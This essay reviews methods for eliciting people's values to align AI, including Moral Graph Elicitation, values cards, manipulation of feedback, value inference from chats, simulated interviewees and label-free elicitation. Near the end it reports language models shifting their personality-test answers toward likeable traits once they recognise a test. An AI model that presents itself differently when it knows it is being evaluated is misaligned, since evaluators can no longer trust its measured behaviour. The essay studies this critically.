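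The cards and arrows form the moral graph. A developer could look up the highest-ranked value for a context and train a model to prefer answers that fit it.

The ranking uses PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values with high scores:

score of *v* = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × the sum of (score of *u* / number of arrows leaving *u*)

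Here *N* is the number of values, the sum covers every value *u* with an arrow to *v*, and *d* is usually 0.85. The score of a value with no outgoing arrows is split equally among all the values. In an invented graph of nurses' values, three arrows lead to "Own up to mistakes", and one leads from that value to "Deserve patients' trust".

| Value | Arrows leading to it | Score | Score if the last arrow is missing |
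|---|---|---|---|
| Protect colleagues | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Follow the rules | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Avoid trouble | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Own up to mistakes | 3 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Deserve patients' trust | 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

"Deserve patients' trust" wins although only one arrow leads to it, because that arrow comes from a value that beat three others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals. The method can therefore find a good value that few people thought of themselves. But the result is also fragile, because without that one arrow the winning value falls to joint last place.

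### The trial

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes.

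The interview produced a card for 97% of participants, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented. Participants also saw where their value had ended up in the graph, next to one value others considered wiser and one others considered less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. The researchers ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, using the method from Anthropic's project, in which people vote on short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation did better on every question about whether people accepted the process.

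These results show that people liked the process and that it can handle divisive topics, but they are weaker evidence of the graph's quality. An appendix to the paper describes the 89% as people who preferred the winning value to their own, but according to the paper, the question was whether a value's position was fair. Someone could consider that position fair and still prefer their own value, just as voters can accept an election as fair and still wish their candidate had won.

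Each arrow also depends on few votes. With 500 people judging three stories each, there were at most 1,500 votes, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows, and fewer if the system also tested arrows it rejected. Suppose only 40% of Americans think a certain change makes someone wiser. If 15 people vote yes or no, there is still a 21% chance that most will say yes and the arrow will go into the graph.

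Klingefjord and colleagues report some evidence that the method picks up expertise. In 60 conversations, someone said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people took part. But it appeared in only about 13 of the 60, and one value on one topic could rise by chance.

Another result, on whether cards apply to new situations, is ambiguous. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which of several values would be wise for their question. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two questions. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise well. But if a card written for a question about rioters' weapons suits a question about abortion equally well, it may be too vague to guide a model on either. The system had also selected cards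 that resembled each participant's own value, which would make the two groups of cards more alike.

### Are values cards harder to fake?

Klingefjord and colleagues claim that values in this form are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate". They argue that only people who regularly act on a value know what it leads them to notice, so a rousing speech or social pressure can't easily make someone claim a value they haven't lived by. This argument has some merit, since a nurse who reports her errors might mention checking the pump's record before she calls the doctor, which someone faking the value might not think of.

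But an impostor can get around this in several ways. When people can't recall living by a value, GPT-4 asks what someone they admire would pay attention to. A nurse who hides her own errors can answer by describing a more honest colleague. GPT-4 also writes the card, and it was trained on enough text about honest nurses to supply convincing details, so the impostor may only need to agree.

Sincere people may also answer inaccurately. The interview asks what they pay attention to when they choose, and Nisbett and Wilson's participants were often wrong about which details had influenced their judgements. A nurse may list what she thinks a good nurse should notice instead of what she actually notices. Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that people know what they look at better than they know how much it influences them. That seems plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

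Their evidence comes from participants' satisfaction. They had a language model rate how ideological each person's first answer was, then asked everyone whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. People whose first answers were ideological were as likely to say yes as anyone else. This counts against the worry that the interview talks ideological people out of their views against their will, but it doesn't show that the cards are true, because someone who had faked a card would also say yes.

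Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to well-meaning participants, such as someone who repeats a slogan without thinking much about it. They leave deliberate manipulation for later work, so their claim is mostly about persuasion rather than lying.

### A card that its owner accepted only in part

The paper includes the full interview with the participant whose first answer the language model rated as most ideological. She wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When questioned further, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant, and that she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She had since changed her mind. This unflattering story is much more informative than her first answer.

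The card GPT-4 wrote is titled "Religious Adherence". Under it, ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs and attend to "feelings of loyalty and blessing". She had mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing, and the card omits her statement that she now thinks about how others would feel.

She accepted the card only for Christians, because she believed that encouraging people of other faiths would mean encouraging a lie. GPT-4 told her the card was about ChatGPT's conversations with her. When it asked again, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value.

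That assurance doesn't fit the project's purpose. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the trial, the aim was a single model for Republicans, Democrats and people of different cultures. The printed card omits the condition she insisted on, so a system that used the card would help Muslims follow Islam, a use she had explicitly rejected. She was sincere and knew what she valued, but the interviewer still recorded a different value.

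Other participants' cards may have fitted them less well than they thought. About 485 people completed a card, but the graph has only 85 values. Unless the graph leaves out many people's values, the system must have matched most people to a card it first wrote for someone else. When asked about these matches, 95% of people said the card represented them well. They may have been right, but Hall's participants often accepted false records of their opinions.

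### How to test the claim

Klingefjord and colleagues say the cards are harder to influence than ordinary statements of values, and an experiment could test this directly. Researchers would show a random half of participants a rousing speech in favour of some value. Some people in each half would then write an ordinary statement of what matters to them, and the others would do the interview and get a card. The claim would be supported if the speech raised the share of people claiming the value by, say, 20 percentage points in the statements but only 5 in the cards.

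Another experiment could test how well interviews expose lying. Researchers would ask some participants to pretend to hold a value they reject, and pay them a bonus if they convinced judges who didn't know who was pretending. The judges would read interviews from some participants and short written statements from the rest. If they caught no more impostors from the interviews than from the statements, interviews would offer no extra protection against lying. The impostors should be allowed to get help from a chatbot, since people who lie in real interviews could do the same.

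The votes on the stories need a test as well. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that GPT-4's biases could influence the graph, because a convincing story might sway people either way. To measure this, researchers could show half of the readers a story in which someone moves from loyalty to trust, and the other half one in which someone moves from trust to loyalty. Suppose that 70% of the first group and 60% of the second say that the person became wiser. Let *a* be the share of readers who accept any well-written story, and *w* the share of the others who think trust is wiser. If nobody rejects both stories, then:

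*a* + (1 − *a*)*w* = 0.70

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) = 0.60

Adding the two lines gives 1 + *a* = 1.30, so 30% of readers accept both stories. Of the others, 0.40/0.70 = 57% think trust is wiser. Opinion is fairly evenly divided, but a majority accepts each story, so the graph would contain two arrows in opposite directions.

The trial's graph had only one small loop of this kind, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as a sign that people's judgements were coherent. But if GPT-4 usually wrote the story for a pair of values in only one direction, contradictions would rarely appear, even if the stories easily swayed people. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest using real stories from participants' conversations, which would reduce the model's influence.

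### What came of it

In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues didn't yet know whether people would prefer a model trained on a moral graph, but said they were training one on a larger graph. Klingefjord's crowdfunding page, *Wise AI*, promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The grant's final report gives no results. It says the money came from other sources and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

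The group's later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), aims more broadly to align companies, markets and governments, as well as AI systems, with what people value. It proposes "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and how their values support one another. The cards' lists of what people attend to are among its examples. The paper describes such models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

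### People who want to steer the model

A method that works with well-meaning participants may fail once the answers affect a product that millions of people use. In the trial, eight people voting the same way could have decided an arrow based on 15 votes. The system chose each person's stories by how closely they matched that person's values, so an organised group could submit similar cards to get the same stories to judge.

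Research on ordinary feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, suggests that insincerity is hard to prevent. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that under existing training methods, raters can pull a model towards their own wishes by lying, and that a single rater who does this can make the model arbitrarily bad for the group.

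Buening and colleagues also proved that any method under which nobody gains by lying must, in the worst case, do *k* times worse for the group than the best possible model, where *k* is the number of raters. With ten raters, the group could get a tenth of the possible benefit. The worst case may be rare, and they offer a method based on medians that nearly removes the incentive to lie. Under certain assumptions about the data, its results approach the best possible ones as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

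Payments are another way to encourage honesty. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken designed an auction for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's answers. Advertisers do best by reporting truthfully how much they want each answer, because what they pay depends on what they report. This makes sense for advertising, but it is a poor way to settle moral questions, since a rich person could outbid a poor person who cares much more.

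### An AI's portrait of a person's values

A developer could have an AI infer people's values from ordinary conversation instead of asking about them. People would be less able to tailor what they said because they wouldn't know which remarks the AI was using.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried to infer 20 people's values from their chats with a bot. The participants were mostly students and young professionals recruited through the researchers' own networks. For about a month, they chatted with "Day", a friendly bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had no instructions to ask about values. A language model then read the chats and filled in Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire on each person's behalf.

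The model's scores matched people's own exactly 30% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing, and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. The model tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75% preferred the chart based on their own answers over the one based on the model's scores.

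The other 25% had varied reasons. One woman realised she had misread some questions. Another thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that the AI's bolder answers suited her better. The survey isn't a perfect standard, so a mismatch doesn't prove the AI was wrong.

Agreement doesn't prove that the AI was right either. One man had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable 5 out of 6. The subject never came up in his chats, and the AI took this silence as indifference and gave it a 2, explaining that it wasn't something he thought about. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues see this as a case of trusting a machine too readily, in which a fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer. He may also have learned something about himself, but the study can't distinguish the two explanations.

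By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. As with the values cards, this shows how convincing the portraits were, but not how accurate they were. If a developer asked users to approve such portraits before training a personal assistant on them, many would probably approve some of the errors.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Some AI researchers would rather infer values from what people do, because actions are harder to fake than words. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what people value unless we already know how rationally they pursue it.

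Suppose that a nurse has kept quiet about every error she noticed. Several combinations of values and ways of choosing explain this equally well:

| What she values | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding trouble | Does what serves her values best | Stays silent |
| Honesty | Gives in to fear | Stays silent |
| Honesty | Always does what serves her values worst | Stays silent |
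| Nothing relevant | Follows a fixed habit | Stays silent |

The mathematical version works for any behaviour. Let π(*s*) be what a person does in situation *s*, and let the reward *R* be 1 when she does π(*s*) and 0 otherwise. A perfectly rational person with reward *R* would behave exactly as she does. So would a perfectly irrational person with reward −*R* who always seeks the lowest reward, and a person with no values who simply follows π. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations also fit whatever she does next.

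Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve this problem. Each of the three explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person would have to describe her values, fears, habits and mistakes separately, so it would probably be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need additional assumptions about people, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

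People still infer one another's values every day, because they share many such assumptions. For example, they assume that someone who lies awake over a choice regrets it, and that people choose badly when they are exhausted. The theorem shows that an AI would need these assumptions too, but it doesn't rule out inferring people's values.

Edelman and colleagues raise a related objection to economists' practice of treating choices as preferences. The choice to put career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or pressure from others. A system trained only on that choice may reinforce the pressure.

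An interviewer can help by asking the nurse whether she was afraid and whether she regrets her silence. But her answers are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. To learn from them, researchers must assume that she usually means what she says and knows what she regrets. Those assumptions are sometimes false, but researchers can study when they fail.

### Simulated interviewees

Developers could also interview people once and then let a language model answer new questions on their behalf. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers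 about 81% of the time. The model therefore predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as they repeated them (69/81).

The simulations were impressively accurate, but only about what people say in a survey. If a nurse exaggerates her honesty in both the interview and the survey, a perfect simulation will reproduce the exaggeration and be scored as fully accurate. Developers who ask the simulation new questions will get answers that repeat the error.

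A later test was less favourable, although it built its simulations from survey data instead of long interviews. In a "mega-study" published in 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with simulations of them, called "digital twins", in 19 studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but so were those of simulations given only basic facts such as age and sex. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because a model that gives everyone the most common answer is often right, even though it doesn't distinguish between individuals. Adding personal detail did improve the correlation.

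The language model may also add its own bias. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) describes how Johannes Eichstaedt and Aadesh Salecha gave various models a 100-item personality test. When the models answered one question at a time with no memory of the others, their scores seemed fairly average. After about five questions in a row, their answers became more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious, and less anxious. Salecha compares the shift to an average person suddenly scoring in the 90th percentile for extroversion. Telling the models at the start that it was a personality test had the same effect. Rewording or reordering the questions didn't reduce the bias, and reversing the scale reduced it only a little.

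Those models were answering for themselves, so a model that imitates a nurse from a two-hour transcript may be less biased. But if her interview makes her seem one point more honest than she is, and the model adds another half point, the simulation will be further from the truth than the interview. Yun and colleagues found that the AI made people look more independent and less traditional than they said they were. This suggests that a model's portrayal of real people can be biased too, though that error concerned tradition rather than likeability.

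Other researchers leave people out of the data collection. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had models label moral judgements using an algorithm that looks for a coherent set of answers. Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on human labels, or better. This method removes the risk that people will shade their answers for an interviewer, but the benchmarks that the team used to score the models contain moral judgements from people. If those people gave the answers they thought others would approve of, a model could score well by learning to do the same.
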